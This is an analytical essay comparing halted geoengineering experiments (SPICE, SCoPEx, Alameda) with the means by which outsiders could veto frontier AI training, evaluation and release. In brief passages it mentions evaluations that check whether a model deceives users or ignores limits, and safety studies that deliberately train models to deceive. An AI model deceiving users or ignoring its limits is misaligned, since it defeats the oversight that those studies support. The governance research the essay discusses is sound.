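# Halted geoengineering experiments and outside vetoes over risky AI research

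## The stopped tests and the AI work compared with them

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. So far it exists almost entirely in computer models. Between 2012 and 2024, three small open-air tests related to it were stopped: the field test of SPICE, a British university project; Harvard University's SCoPEx; and a sea-salt spraying test in Alameda, California. Opponents, a public funder, an advisory committee, a landlord and the researchers themselves all played some part in stopping them. A similar dispute surrounds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day and the few companies that build them. Many people regard parts of that work as dangerous, and it is far from clear who outside a company could forbid any of it.

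Researchers have studied two methods of solar geoengineering in most depth. Stratospheric aerosol injection would scatter fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo temporarily lowered global temperatures. Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea salt particles into low clouds over the ocean so that the clouds reflect more light. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) reports that scientists understand the likely effect on global temperature reasonably well but are much less sure about the effects on rainfall, monsoons and ecosystems, and about how these would differ between regions. Most reflective particles soon fall out of the air, so a large programme would have to keep spraying, and a sudden halt could raise temperatures very fast. Scientific American's *High-Profile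 Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* explains that specialists call this "termination shock".

Models alone cannot settle all of this, because they depend on measurements of the real atmosphere. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind SCoPEx, gave the example of calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk. It might destroy less ozone and cause less heating in the stratosphere than sulfate, the most studied material, but it does not occur naturally there and nobody knows exactly how it would react. The group also warned that the limits of current simulations may make solar geoengineering look too good. Even a person hostile to the technology could accept that as an argument for outdoor work.

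The tests were small. SPICE would have pumped 150 litres of water, about two baths, to a height of one kilometre. This would have taken an hour and a half at the rate of 100 kg an hour given in The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*. SCoPEx would have released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material into a parcel of air a kilometre long and a hundred metres across. If the material spread evenly, its concentration would have been at most about a quarter of a milligram per cubic metre. The Alameda team planned three sprays a day, four days a week, for 20 weeks, according to Bush's *A trial of cloud-brightening technology sparks controversy in a California city* (2024). This was by far the largest of the three tests by weight, though still under 100 tons of sea salt a year by Talati's figure.

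Opponents of SPICE and SCoPEx mostly objected to what such tests might lead to. The campaigning organisation ETC Group said SCoPEx's most consequential effects would be political, because the experiment would make geoengineering look legitimate. Others feared moral hazard, meaning that politicians who expect a technical remedy may put off cutting emissions. David Keith, one of the two Harvard professors who began SCoPEx, agreed that this concern was legitimate but said it did not justify forgoing research, and he compared it to complaining that airbags encourage careless driving, as Frumkin and Peng report in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*.

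At Alameda, Nikki Reich of the Center for International Environmental Law argued that experiments are either unnecessary or uncontrolled, because nobody can test the planetary effects at scale or undo them afterwards. The claim that they are unnecessary seems weak. Modellers need to know how chalk dust reacts with ozone-destroying chemicals, and releasing a kilogram of it can show that, even though it can't show what happens to the monsoon. The claim that they are uncontrolled is a serious objection to any large experiment.

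### The three tests

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) began in 2010 to study whether particles could cool the planet and how to deliver them. Its field test would have pumped water up a hose hanging from a tethered balloon, at one-twentieth of the full height, to learn how the balloon and tether move. Matthew Watson of Bristol University, who led the project, announced the cancellation in *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer.

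SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, would have used a propelled balloon at an altitude of about 20 km to release particles and then measure the air around them. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) describes it as what would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection. Jinnah, Talati and their colleagues served on the independent advisory committee that Harvard convened in 2019. The balloon never flew, even for an equipment test planned for 2021 in Kiruna, Sweden, that would have released no particles.

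The Alameda test did begin, with University of Washington researchers spraying salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that now houses a museum, to study how the particles spread. The test involved no clouds. The project's director told the council that they sprayed on six days in March and April 2024, for under three minutes each time, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*.

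| | SPICE field test | SCoPEx | Alameda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | 150 litres of water | 100 g to 2 kg of calcium carbonate, possibly sulfates later | Sea-salt particles, under 100 tons a year |
| Who ran it | Researchers from four UK universities, led from Bristol | Frank Keutsch and David Keith, Harvard | University of Washington |
| Who paid | UK research councils, mainly the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) | Harvard research funds and donations to its geoengineering programme | Backed by the nonprofit SilverLining; about $1 million a year |
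| Who objected | More than 50 organisations, with ETC Group in the lead | Saami Council, environmental groups | Environmental groups, residents, city councillors |
| Who took the final decision | The project partners | The research team | Alameda City Council |
| Date | 16 May 2012 | Announced 18 March 2024 | 5 June 2024 |

An outside authority issued the final refusal only in Alameda. The researchers themselves ended SPICE's field test and SCoPEx. The second-to-last row of the table needs some defence because people close to the events have described them differently.

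For SPICE, Watson wrote that all the project partners agreed to call off the test, and his reasons included the lack of international rules and an undisclosed patent application. Physics World reported that the team also gave another reason, that EPSRC had not approved the test. The designers of the funder's review claim that applying their framework resulted in the withdrawal. They make this claim in REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research. They had an interest in showing that their research made a difference, so the claim should be treated with some caution. It is still compatible with Watson's account, because a funder can withhold approval until the researchers themselves call off the test.

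The record on SCoPEx is clearer. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) stated that the research team told it in late 2023 that they intended to suspend the project. Harvard's announcement dated the decision to August of that year. Keutsch said it was time for him to focus on other research. Keith, who had by then moved to Chicago, said that critical press coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead with the project. Both explanations are probably true, and neither man described an order from anyone to stop.

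### Four kinds of AI work

A company does at least four different things with a frontier model, and a veto over AI research would mean something different for each.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model or further improves it. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Thousands of specialised chips adjust these weights over weeks or months until the model handles language, computer code and images well. Shorter runs afterwards teach it particular skills and ways of behaving. Anyone who wanted to veto a training run would have to act before or during it, when even the developers can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do.

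An evaluation is a test of a finished or unfinished model. Some evaluations resemble school examinations. In others, testers give the model software tools and a task, and watch whether it can, for example, break into a computer network they built for the test. They may also check whether it deceives its users or ignores their limits. This kind of evaluation carries some risk if the practice network is connected to the outside world. But vetoing it would remove the information needed to decide whether to veto anything else. SCoPEx presented the same difficulty, because the risks it was meant to measure were left unmeasured when it ended.

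Internal deployment is the company's use of the model in its own work. Employees might have it write software, analyse results or help design the next model. This often starts before any customer has seen the model, and outsiders may not know about it.

Public release makes the model available to customers or to everyone. A company can switch off a model it offers through its own website, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download, because anyone may have kept a copy.

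In geoengineering, the important boundary is between laboratory and outdoor research. Talati notes that research in any field carries more environmental and political risk once it moves from closed settings to open ones. AI research has no single boundary like this. Public release is the most obvious one, but a model with access to a company's internal systems, or to the internet during an evaluation, already affects the world to some degree before then.

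The comparison is also awkward because the projects differ in scale. SPICE was a scale model, and SCoPEx would have used a few kilograms of material where a working programme would need vast tonnages. A frontier training run is full size and produces the model that the company may go on to use and sell. Opponents of the geoengineering tests could accept that the test itself was harmless and still oppose what it might lead to, while opponents of a training run can object to the product directly. A closer match for SCoPEx would be a safety experiment in which researchers deliberately train a small model to misbehave so that they can study it.

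Talati herself cites AI as a warning to her own field. She argues that companies spread AI before anyone had agreed on oversight, and that the public's eventual reaction, which might include stopping some uses, could damage the useful applications along with the harmful ones.

### Formal and de facto vetoes

A formal veto is a recognised power, held by someone other than the researchers, to forbid a piece of work. A de facto veto is the ability to stop the work without that power, by delaying it, applying pressure or withdrawing something it needs.

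Alameda's veto was formal, but it came from an unexpected source, the museum ship's landlord. The researchers maintained that they needed no federal, state or local permit, according to *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment* (Begert, 2024). The city, however, leased space to the ship, and it cited a breach of that lease when it halted the spraying in the spring, according to *City responds to questions* (City of Alameda, 2024). The council's vote in June made the halt final.

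The SPICE balloon test ended largely because of delay, and nobody had to forbid it. Watson explained that the balloon data lost value as the project neared its end, so any postponement would be "a de facto cancellation". The Saami Council, which represents the Saami people of Sweden and neighbouring countries, had no authority over Harvard, but its 2021 letter helped to halt the Kiruna flight. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, also decided not to fly it.

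SCoPEx's advisory committee falls between the two definitions. It could only advise Harvard, and a member wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that governance did not mean the committee saying "jump" and the team jumping. But the team had publicly promised not to fly in Sweden without a formal recommendation from the committee, which gave the committee something close to a formal veto for as long as the team kept its promise.

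The distinction between formal and de facto vetoes also applies to AI. A government that licensed training runs would hold a formal veto over them. A supplier that cut off a company's computing power, or engineers who refused to work on a model, could have the same effect without any right to forbid the work. A formal refusal has an author and a date, and somebody can challenge it. With a de facto veto, there may be nobody to appeal to, and people may disagree years later about whether it was a veto at all.

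Five questions help to compare one means of stopping work with another, whether the work is a balloon flight or a training run.

1. Who holds it? The holder may be a government, a funder, a landlord or a committee, and may or may not answer to the people whom the work affects.
2. What does it withhold? It could be legal permission, money, a site, a recommendation or computing power. The answer sets the limits of the veto. Alameda withheld one ship's deck, and the research team began at once to look for other sites.
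3. What triggers it? The SCoPEx team asked its committee to review the Swedish flight. Alameda's officials learned about the spraying from the news.
4. On what evidence does the holder use it? Alameda's staff found no danger to health or the environment and recommended letting the test continue, but the council overruled them, as Karlamangla and Flavelle (2024) describe in *California City Leaders End Cloud-Brightening Test, Overruling Staff*. In City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) the city listed the council's concerns, among them the lack of notice, the lack of contact with regulators and the nearness of the spraying to young people, as well as a wish for more analysis of the health effects. A safety study could answer only some of these.
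5. How can the researchers get it lifted? The SCoPEx committee recommended suspending the Swedish flight until a fuller process of public engagement had taken place, which at least told the team what to do next. Alameda's staff had drawn up conditions under which spraying could resume, such as air-quality monitors and written confirmation from regulators. The council turned down the request outright, and the researchers could only urge it to reconsider.

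## Funders who can withhold money

A public funder has no legal power to forbid an experiment, but it can decline to pay for one, which has much the same effect on a university team that depends on a single grant. EPSRC could withhold money from the SPICE balloon test in this way.

### How SPICE got its grant

SPICE came out of a "sandpit", an intensive workshop that EPSRC and its partners held from 15 to 19 March 2010, where researchers who had often never met formed teams, devised projects and competed for money. Cressey explains in *Canceled* (2012) that a director and several mentors steered the discussions and recommended which projects to fund, but could not receive any of the money. The director was Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter. SPICE won a grant of £1.6 million, then about $2.6 million.

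The organisers tried to include ethics by inviting Duncan McLaren, who then ran Friends of the Earth Scotland, to be provocative. He raised the subject, but the discussion did not last. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016), who interviewed many of those involved for *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation*, report that Britain's research council for the social sciences had stayed away and that the organisers picked only two social scientists. One senior participant recalled that the funders turned to the wider ethics only at the end, once they saw what they had agreed to pay for.

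EPSRC then paid for a series of public discussion groups, which the psychologist Nick Pidgeon ran independently of the engineers. It also added a stage gate before the balloon test. At a stage gate, a funder releases money for the next part of a project only if the team meets stated conditions. The gate covered only the balloon test, so the modelling and laboratory work that made up most of SPICE could continue.

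### The gate

A panel of five interviewed the SPICE team on 15 June 2011. Phil Macnaghten of Durham University, who had studied public concerns about nanotechnology, chaired it. The other members were the sociologist Brian Wynne, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer, and McLaren, who had raised ethics at the sandpit. According to REF, EPSRC asked the panel to check that the team could run the test "safely and responsibly" and had thought about the future uses of its research as well as how to run the test.

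Richard Owen, who worked on what EPSRC later called responsible innovation, had developed five criteria for the panel. Fondazione Bassetti's *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) gives the wording of the criteria.

| Criterion | Panel's judgement | What the panel still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified, managed and deemed acceptable | Met | Nothing further |
| Compliant with relevant regulations | Met | Nothing further |
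| Clear communication of the nature and purpose of the project | More needed | A communications plan to inform public debate |
| Applications and impacts described and mechanisms put in place to review these | More needed | A review of the risks and uncertainties of solar geoengineering |
| Mechanisms identified to understand public and stakeholder views | More needed | Engagement with a wider range of interested groups |

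An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two rows, and SPICE would have passed. Questions about where the test might lead and what other people thought of it held the project up.

The panel called its verdict "pass pending", which caused a good deal of confusion. One member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel and EPSRC had agreed that failing a single criterion meant failing the whole review, which created some pressure to choose "pass pending" over "fail". He thought the scientists took the verdict as a pass with some paperwork outstanding, whereas the panel meant that they would pass if they produced the work and it was good enough. Watson's blog post the next day said that the team had passed, pending some further effort. On 14 September the universities of Bristol and Cambridge and one of the funders announced that the test would probably take place within months,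 and cited the review as evidence that they were acting responsibly. That November, Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* that the project "remains under review".

Another member had expected to review a geoengineering technology but found himself discussing whether a balloon would stay up at one kilometre. He was unsure whether this was lack of vision or clever manipulation. He wrote to EPSRC to ask for something meaningful to review next time, but the panel never met again.

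### The campaign and the delay

Opposition had grown over the summer, and the September announcement gave campaigners a deadline. Late that month, ETC Group and more than 50 other organisations wrote to Chris Huhne, the energy and climate secretary. ETC Group's *Open letter about SPICE geoengineering test* (2011) asked the government and the research councils to suspend the project. The campaigners called the apparatus the "Trojan Hose". Diana Bronson of ETC Group explained in Geoengineering Monitor's *No SPICE in our skies, say environmental justice groups* that they did not mind the water but objected to hardware that could later spray sulfates.

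Their legal argument rested on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty whose members had called in October 2010 for a moratorium on geoengineering activities that exempted small studies in controlled settings. In the *SPICE Opposition Letter*, the signatories said that a kilometre-high hose was not in a controlled setting and that the test would try out equipment rather than gather specific scientific data. The second point is partly wrong. According to an account from inside the project in The Conversation, the team wanted to measure how the balloon and hose moved in wind, to check the computer models behind the design of a 20 km version. These measurements are data about hardware, so the campaigners were roughly right about the test's purpose.

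Some supporters of geoengineering research disliked the test for nearly the same reason. David Keith, later of SCoPEx, told the BBC that the test's only goal was to make delivery a little cheaper, though cost was the one problem solar geoengineering did not have. Stilgoe (2015) quotes Keith in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* but takes a kinder view of the test, arguing that researchers had treated the method's low cost as settled and that the SPICE engineers reopened the question.

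The government declined to act, and its energy department replied that research councils, not ministers, decide on particular projects, according to Geoengineering Politics' *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011). EPSRC, one of those councils, had already postponed the test on 29 September so that the team could consult more widely, and a second review would have to approve the results. Watson wrote in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011) that the panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE scientists supported it. Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon, said winter weather would now push the flight to the spring, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*.

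The panel had asked for the extra work in June, but nobody postponed anything until the letter arrived. The campaign probably determined when EPSRC acted, but the reasons for acting probably came from the panel.

### The patent

A second problem arose inside the project over a patent application for an apparatus to spread particles in the stratosphere from a balloon or airship. Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been one of the sandpit's mentors, had filed it with Hunt and his Cambridge colleague Chris Burgoyne before anyone proposed SPICE. Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project, which caused many members, including him, "significant discomfort". All the partners had agreed to publish their results and not to profit from them.

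People disagree about who knew what. Davidson said that EPSRC was well aware he might have intellectual property before it approved the project, and that he had kept out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. According to the insider account in The Conversation, too, the funders heard of the potential conflict before awarding the grant. Tim Kruger, another mentor, knew that Davidson was looking into commercial opportunities but not that he had applied for a patent, and was unhappy to find out. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, and Hunt said that any income would go to a trust for climate causes. EPSRC began an outside investigation.

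None of the panel's five criteria covered who might profit from the technology, so SPICE could have passed all five without anyone discovering the patent. *Start Research on Climate Engineering* (Long, Loy and Morgan, 2015) cites the project as an example of how not to proceed, and its checklist for funders includes vested interests alongside value, risk, transparency and legal requirements. This looks like an improvement on the SPICE criteria.

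### Why the team gave up

The team cancelled the test in May 2012 and gave more than one reason. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) collects statements from the people most closely involved.

Watson's first reason for halting the test was the lack of international rules. He personally felt that even a harmless scale model was "somewhat premature", though he added that many in SPICE would disagree. His other reasons were the patent and the time needed to discuss both issues. Elsewhere he gave the patent more weight, calling the conflict of interest a decisive factor, according to Nature's *A charter for geoengineering*. Hunt said more bluntly that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead, that it was "their money", and that the team had had enough of waiting. Cox said that SPICE had never cleared the gate and that this alone was reason enough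 to postpone.

Each of these men had some stake in the version he gave. Hunt's name was on the patent, so he had reason to dwell on EPSRC's slowness. Cox had directed the sandpit where Davidson was a mentor. Watson had to keep working with EPSRC and Hunt.

The lack of international rules seems the weakest explanation. It may have influenced Watson, but it can't explain why the test was cancelled when it was, because there were also no rules when the sandpit recommended the project in March 2010 or when the partners announced the flight in September 2011. The patent fits the timing better. It came to light during the delay or not long before, and it hurt the team's credibility just as they were setting out to win over sceptics. But the team could have fixed this problem, and they were already trying to make clear that nobody meant to use the patent for profit.

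The remaining explanation is the gate. The team had originally scheduled the flight for October 2011, and if EPSRC had funded the test without conditions, the balloon would very probably have flown that autumn, with or without the patent. Once EPSRC had postponed the flight, the falling value of the data was enough to end it. The gate cannot explain everything, since the researchers made the final decision themselves after meeting EPSRC and Owen. But REF's claim that the framework led to the withdrawal is more accurate than the view that the scientists stopped purely out of conscience.

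The gate had little effect on SPICE as a whole. The modelling and particle research continued, and Hunt's group flew kites to study how wind moves a line. In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie worries about a wider effect. Scientists and funders have many topics to choose from, and a prominent failure over a harmless test may lead them to avoid geoengineering.

### What a later funder did differently

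For more than a decade, British public funders paid for no outdoor tests of this kind. Then in May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to back speculative research, announced a climate cooling programme of about £57 million, some 35 times the SPICE grant, that included a handful of small outdoor experiments. One of the teams, Hunt's, planned to send milligrams of mineral dust up by balloon, expose them to the stratosphere and bring them back without releasing any.

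ARIA set its conditions at the start, whereas EPSRC had added its gate after choosing the project. Before any outdoor test, a team had to publish an assessment of the environmental effects and consult people living nearby. ARIA ruled out toxic releases, required the effects to be short-lived and reversible, and appointed an independent committee to oversee the programme.

This addresses part of the problem at SPICE, because researchers who know the terms before they accept the money are less likely to mistake them for a formality. It does less to address the campaigners' main objection. Stilgoe writes that the SPICE team first thought of its public as the people who might see the balloon go up, while its critics meant the whole world. Consulting the neighbours returns to the team's narrower view. A funder with a programme to deliver also wants its experiments to go ahead, and EPSRC's panel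 had already felt some of that pressure with one small balloon.

### Who pays for frontier AI

EPSRC had leverage over the balloon test because it was the only funder, the researcher could not replace its money, and it lost nothing if the balloon did not fly. A large AI company has several sources of money and can replace a funder that withdraws, and its funders stand to lose if the research stops.

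Investors come closest, and they already use stage gates. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October. This was a stage gate in EPSRC's sense, but the condition concerned the company's legal form. An investor could also hold back half its money until outside assessors had examined a model, provided that somebody other than the company paid the assessors.

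Investors have little reason to withhold money. They profit if the company grows, and refusing to invest lowers the value of what they already own. A cautious investor may also lose its place to another. The $40 billion OpenAI raised was roughly 15,000 times the SPICE grant, but it came from a group of investors, and OpenAI had other sources of income. An investor's leverage is probably greatest when a company is spending far more than it earns and has not yet closed its next round. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, so outside investors have much less leverage over them.

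Customers are even more scattered. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying. A large business customer could make demands, but customers buy a model after the company has trained it. Cancelling can reduce the money for the next training run, but it is a slow and uncertain way to stop one.

Suppliers of computing power could act faster. An AI company usually rents at least some of the chips for a training run from a cloud provider, and cloud providers have cut off customers before. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over violent posts, and the site was down for about five weeks until it found another host. A training run is much harder to move than a website, so a similar refusal could delay an AI company by months.

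The companies have been reducing this exposure. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs, in an agreement that also committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

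Suppliers also earn more when their customers train more. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a non-binding plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paid out as each gigawatt of data centres using its systems came into service. The staged payments would have rewarded faster building. The main bottleneck in the supply chain is probably the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, regardless of who designs them. But if TSMC refused an order, the chips already installed would keep running, and it has no way of knowing what any of them are used for.

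Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's contract was equal to at most half a per cent of the SoftBank-led round. A government that withdrew such a contract would embarrass the company and might frighten its other customers, but the company could still pay for a training run.

These payers could stop a company if they all acted together, but arranging that would take something like a law or a treaty, which would then be the means of control instead of the money.

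### Where a grant-maker could still stop AI work

University research on AI looks much more like SPICE, and EPSRC pays for some of it. In 2024 EPSRC ran a grant scheme with the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) on protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) describes a separate second phase of funding. A funder that pays in phases can ask harder questions before the next phase, for instance before paying for a larger version of a study in which researchers train a model to deceive people.

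Funders already have some of the means to stop risky projects. UKRI, the umbrella body that now includes EPSRC, expects each team with a large programme grant to set up an independent advisory board. Its guidance treats these boards as crucial for identifying projects to shut down, with the stated aim of freeing money for more promising work. A funder could add safety as a ground for closure, though the board would then need members who could judge it.

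The state can also restrict AI research through public computing. Few universities own enough chips to train a large model, so researchers without company backing depend on machines such as Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. Whoever allocates time on it can refuse an experiment or ask for changes before the run starts. In one respect this is more power than EPSRC had over SPICE, since the funder would control the equipment as well as the money.

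But a determined AI researcher has more ways around a funder's refusal than Watson had. Small experiments need only a downloadable model and a few rented chips, and a company may be glad to pay for work that a public funder turned down. Refusals would therefore be most effective at stopping expensive academic projects that no company wants. Many of those are likely to be safety studies. If Currie is right about how scientists respond to a public failure, a few badly handled refusals could reduce the number of researchers who check the companies' claims.

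## Advisory committees and company safety boards

Harvard paid for SCoPEx from its own research funds and donations, so no public funder could hold the project at a stage gate. In 2019 the university set up an outside committee to do a similar job. AI companies also pay for their own research, and two of the most prominent, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given a committee, a foundation or a trust some power over their managers. Both have also promised in writing to stop work under certain conditions.

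### Harvard's committee

Researchers at Harvard first proposed SCoPEx in 2014. They needed a new kind of flying platform, a gondola with propellers and a winch that would hang from a balloon for several hours. The gondola would release chalk dust and then fly back through the cloud to measure the air. According to Scientific American, Keith said that new models predicted an ozone loss of less than 3% in the treated air. He wanted the flight to test whether the models were wrong.

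Harvard first appointed a search committee so that the researchers would not choose the advisory committee's members themselves. The search committee consisted of Chris Field of Stanford University, Peter Frumhoff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Jane Long, a retired government-laboratory scientist who had co-written the 2015 checklist for funders. They recommended a chair, Louise Bedsworth, and helped her find the other members. Keutsch, the dean of engineering, and the vice provost for research still had a say in the advisory committee's terms of reference, according to the Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance*. The committee advised the same three people.

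The SCoPEx Advisory Committee's task was to recommend whether SCoPEx could proceed and under what conditions. Its *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* lists the matters it had to consider: the quality and importance of the science, the risks, how well the team managed them, and how to involve people outside the project. The committee could add other issues. The vice provost was free to disregard its advice. But Keutsch had said publicly that the committee would have to approve the tests, and the Keutsch Group had also made a promise about the Swedish flight, so Harvard could have overruled the committee only by making the research team break its word.

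Geoengineering Monitor (2021) complained that all the members of the SCoPEx advisory committee were based in the United States, and that a small group of scientists chosen by Harvard had appointed them. The membership later broadened to include Leonard Nurse of the University of the West Indies and Masahiro Sugiyama of the University of Tokyo. The criticism of Harvard's role is harder to answer. Harvard had said it wanted SCoPEx to help build a research programme with useful field experiments, so a committee that opposed all field experiments would have contradicted the university that created it. Still, the committee advised against going ahead with the only flight it had to consider.

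The members had no model to follow and began with "a blank piece of paper", as Bedsworth wrote in Legal Planet. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) lists the five areas of the framework they produced: engineering and safety, scientific merit, financial transparency, legal compliance and societal engagement. Sikina Jinnah, a political scientist, co-chaired the committee in its later years. The financial review addressed the gap that Davidson's patent application had exposed at SPICE. Only the societal engagement area gave any room to the objection from Sweden that nobody should do this research anywhere.

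### The flight from Kiruna

The first flight was only an equipment test, meant to show whether the gondola could steer and hold its height, and whether its power, navigation and communications worked. The American company Raven Aerostar had agreed to launch it but could no longer obtain launch services, and the team found no other American operator that could launch it in early summer 2021. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation could launch from its Esrange base near Kiruna. The corporation's study of past winds showed the gondola landing in areas where very few people lived, which the team counted as a safety advantage. The team also pointed out that scientists and companies had flown more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019.

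Kiruna lies in the Saami homeland, and the team had not consulted the Saami. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the Saami's intervention, reports that they learned of the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, a group that campaigns against geoengineering.

The team had asked the committee to decide by 15 February 2021. Later that month, with no decision yet, the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups sent the committee an *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*. They demanded that the committee and the Swedish Space Corporation cancel the flight, and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. Åsa Larsson-Blind, the council's vice president, accepted that the balloon itself posed little risk but objected to it as "a piece of the puzzle" in developing the technology.

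In *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021), Keith said that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the Swedish government, and had offered to talk to the Saami Council once it raised concerns, but the council declined. Larsson-Blind explained that people would see any dialogue as a negotiation, as if the council would accept the test after a few adjustments. *Dimming the midnight sun?* gives background to this refusal. Indigenous groups have often found that "consultation" meant hearing about a decision already made, and that they could stop a project only early on, before its backers had spent much on it.

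The same study contrasts Kiruna with a cloud-brightening experiment at Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Researchers there sought the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners of the area, and a Manduburra observer took part. The experiment went ahead. This is decent evidence that asking first helps, but the Saami Council might still have refused if Harvard had asked in time, because Larsson-Blind opposed such tests wherever they took place.

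On 7 March the launch company, the Swedish Space Corporation, was still defending the flight, which its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) described as a test of equipment rather than a geoengineering experiment. On 31 March it cancelled the flight, in a joint decision with Harvard according to the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*. The same day, the committee recommended that no SCoPEx research take place in Sweden before public engagement there, which it said would probably delay the launch until 2022, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The research team said it fully supported the advice.

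Either decision would have kept the balloon on the ground, because the team could not fly without a launch company and had promised not to fly without the committee's approval. The Saami Council's letter probably caused both decisions. The researchers and the committee had planned to start consulting the public only for the flights that released particles, but they moved this forward because of the letter. On this evidence, the committee acted mainly as a channel for other people's opposition. That still helped the opponents, who could write to a body with a recognised say over the flight and got an answer in less than six weeks.

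### From suspension to cancellation

The committee had set a condition for the flight, but it was hard to meet because the people who most needed to be heard in the planned "listening-based" exercise in Sweden wanted the project ended. The Saami Council later asked Harvard to cancel SCoPEx altogether, in a letter that more than 30 Indigenous organisations signed. Campaigners welcomed the suspension but rejected its terms, arguing in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* that consultation could not resolve the risks of the technology. Bedsworth confirms that the engagement never took place. The researchers considered a site in the United States but never flew there either.

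Harvard announced the end of SCoPEx on 18 March 2024. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock, dates the project's suspension to August 2023, a date taken from the advisory committee's final report. The committee's statement on the day of the announcement gives late 2023 instead. On either date, Harvard told the public months after the committee knew, which is odd for a project that had so strongly emphasized its openness.

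Explanations for SCoPEx's failure also differ, though they are compatible. Keutsch wanted to do other research, Keith complained about activists and the press, and Jinnah and Dove mention problems with public engagement and several technical issues. *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) attributes the failure to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous people. By the end of 2023, SCoPEx had lost its launch site and been delayed by more than two years. Keith had left, and the project still did not have the committee's recommendation.

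The committee never gave a verdict on the experiment itself. Jinnah told UC Santa Cruz, her university, that she and some other members would have needed to see more work on engagement before recommending that it go ahead. If the team had pressed for an answer in 2023, the committee might well have told it to wait again.

### What the members concluded

In a 2024 *Science* article, Jinnah and colleagues argue that research governance causes less friction when it is already in place and is standardised or centralised instead of being invented for each experiment. In separate reflections, the members explain where the friction came from.

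Much of the committee's difficulty came from timing. Harvard created it after SCoPEx had been under way for several years, so the members could not influence the early choices, and outsiders saw them as an afterthought or, worse, as a way to justify the project. Talati adds that Harvard had set up the committee for a domestic experiment, which was then moved to Sweden. There was also a practical dispute over who should consult the public. Researchers would be asking people to approve the researchers' own work, while committee members would have to judge a process they had organised. Bedsworth thought a research team needed its own social scientists, on a par with its physicists and engineers.

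Jinnah therefore advises future teams to engage people as early as possible, include engagement specialists while designing the research, avoid assuming they know what communities will worry about, and be ready to change the plan in response. Changing the plan is the most demanding of these, and it is not always enough. In the Saami case, only cancellation would have satisfied the council.

Jinnah and Dove go further and argue that case-by-case governance should be a last resort, used only where no common system exists. A standing body would have precedents to draw on, and its members would not owe their positions to any single project. It could also tell researchers, before they chose a balloon or launch site, what they would have to show. But such a body might make outdoor experiments routine, which the Saami Council and ETC Group wanted to prevent. It would also need someone to run it,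 and according to Talati, no existing international institution can or will do this for solar geoengineering. ARIA's oversight committee, on which she sits, covers only what ARIA funds. Stardust Solutions, a start-up that has raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, has no outside overseer.

Another weakness of voluntary committees is that they burden only the researchers who accept them, and other researchers learn from what happens to those who do. One of SCoPEx's leaders said afterwards that, if the team did this again, "we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth feared that others would reach the same conclusion.

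### OpenAI's committee and foundation

AI companies have already met part of the committee members' request, because their oversight bodies are permanent and do not depend on a single project. But each body oversees one company, under rules that the company helped write.

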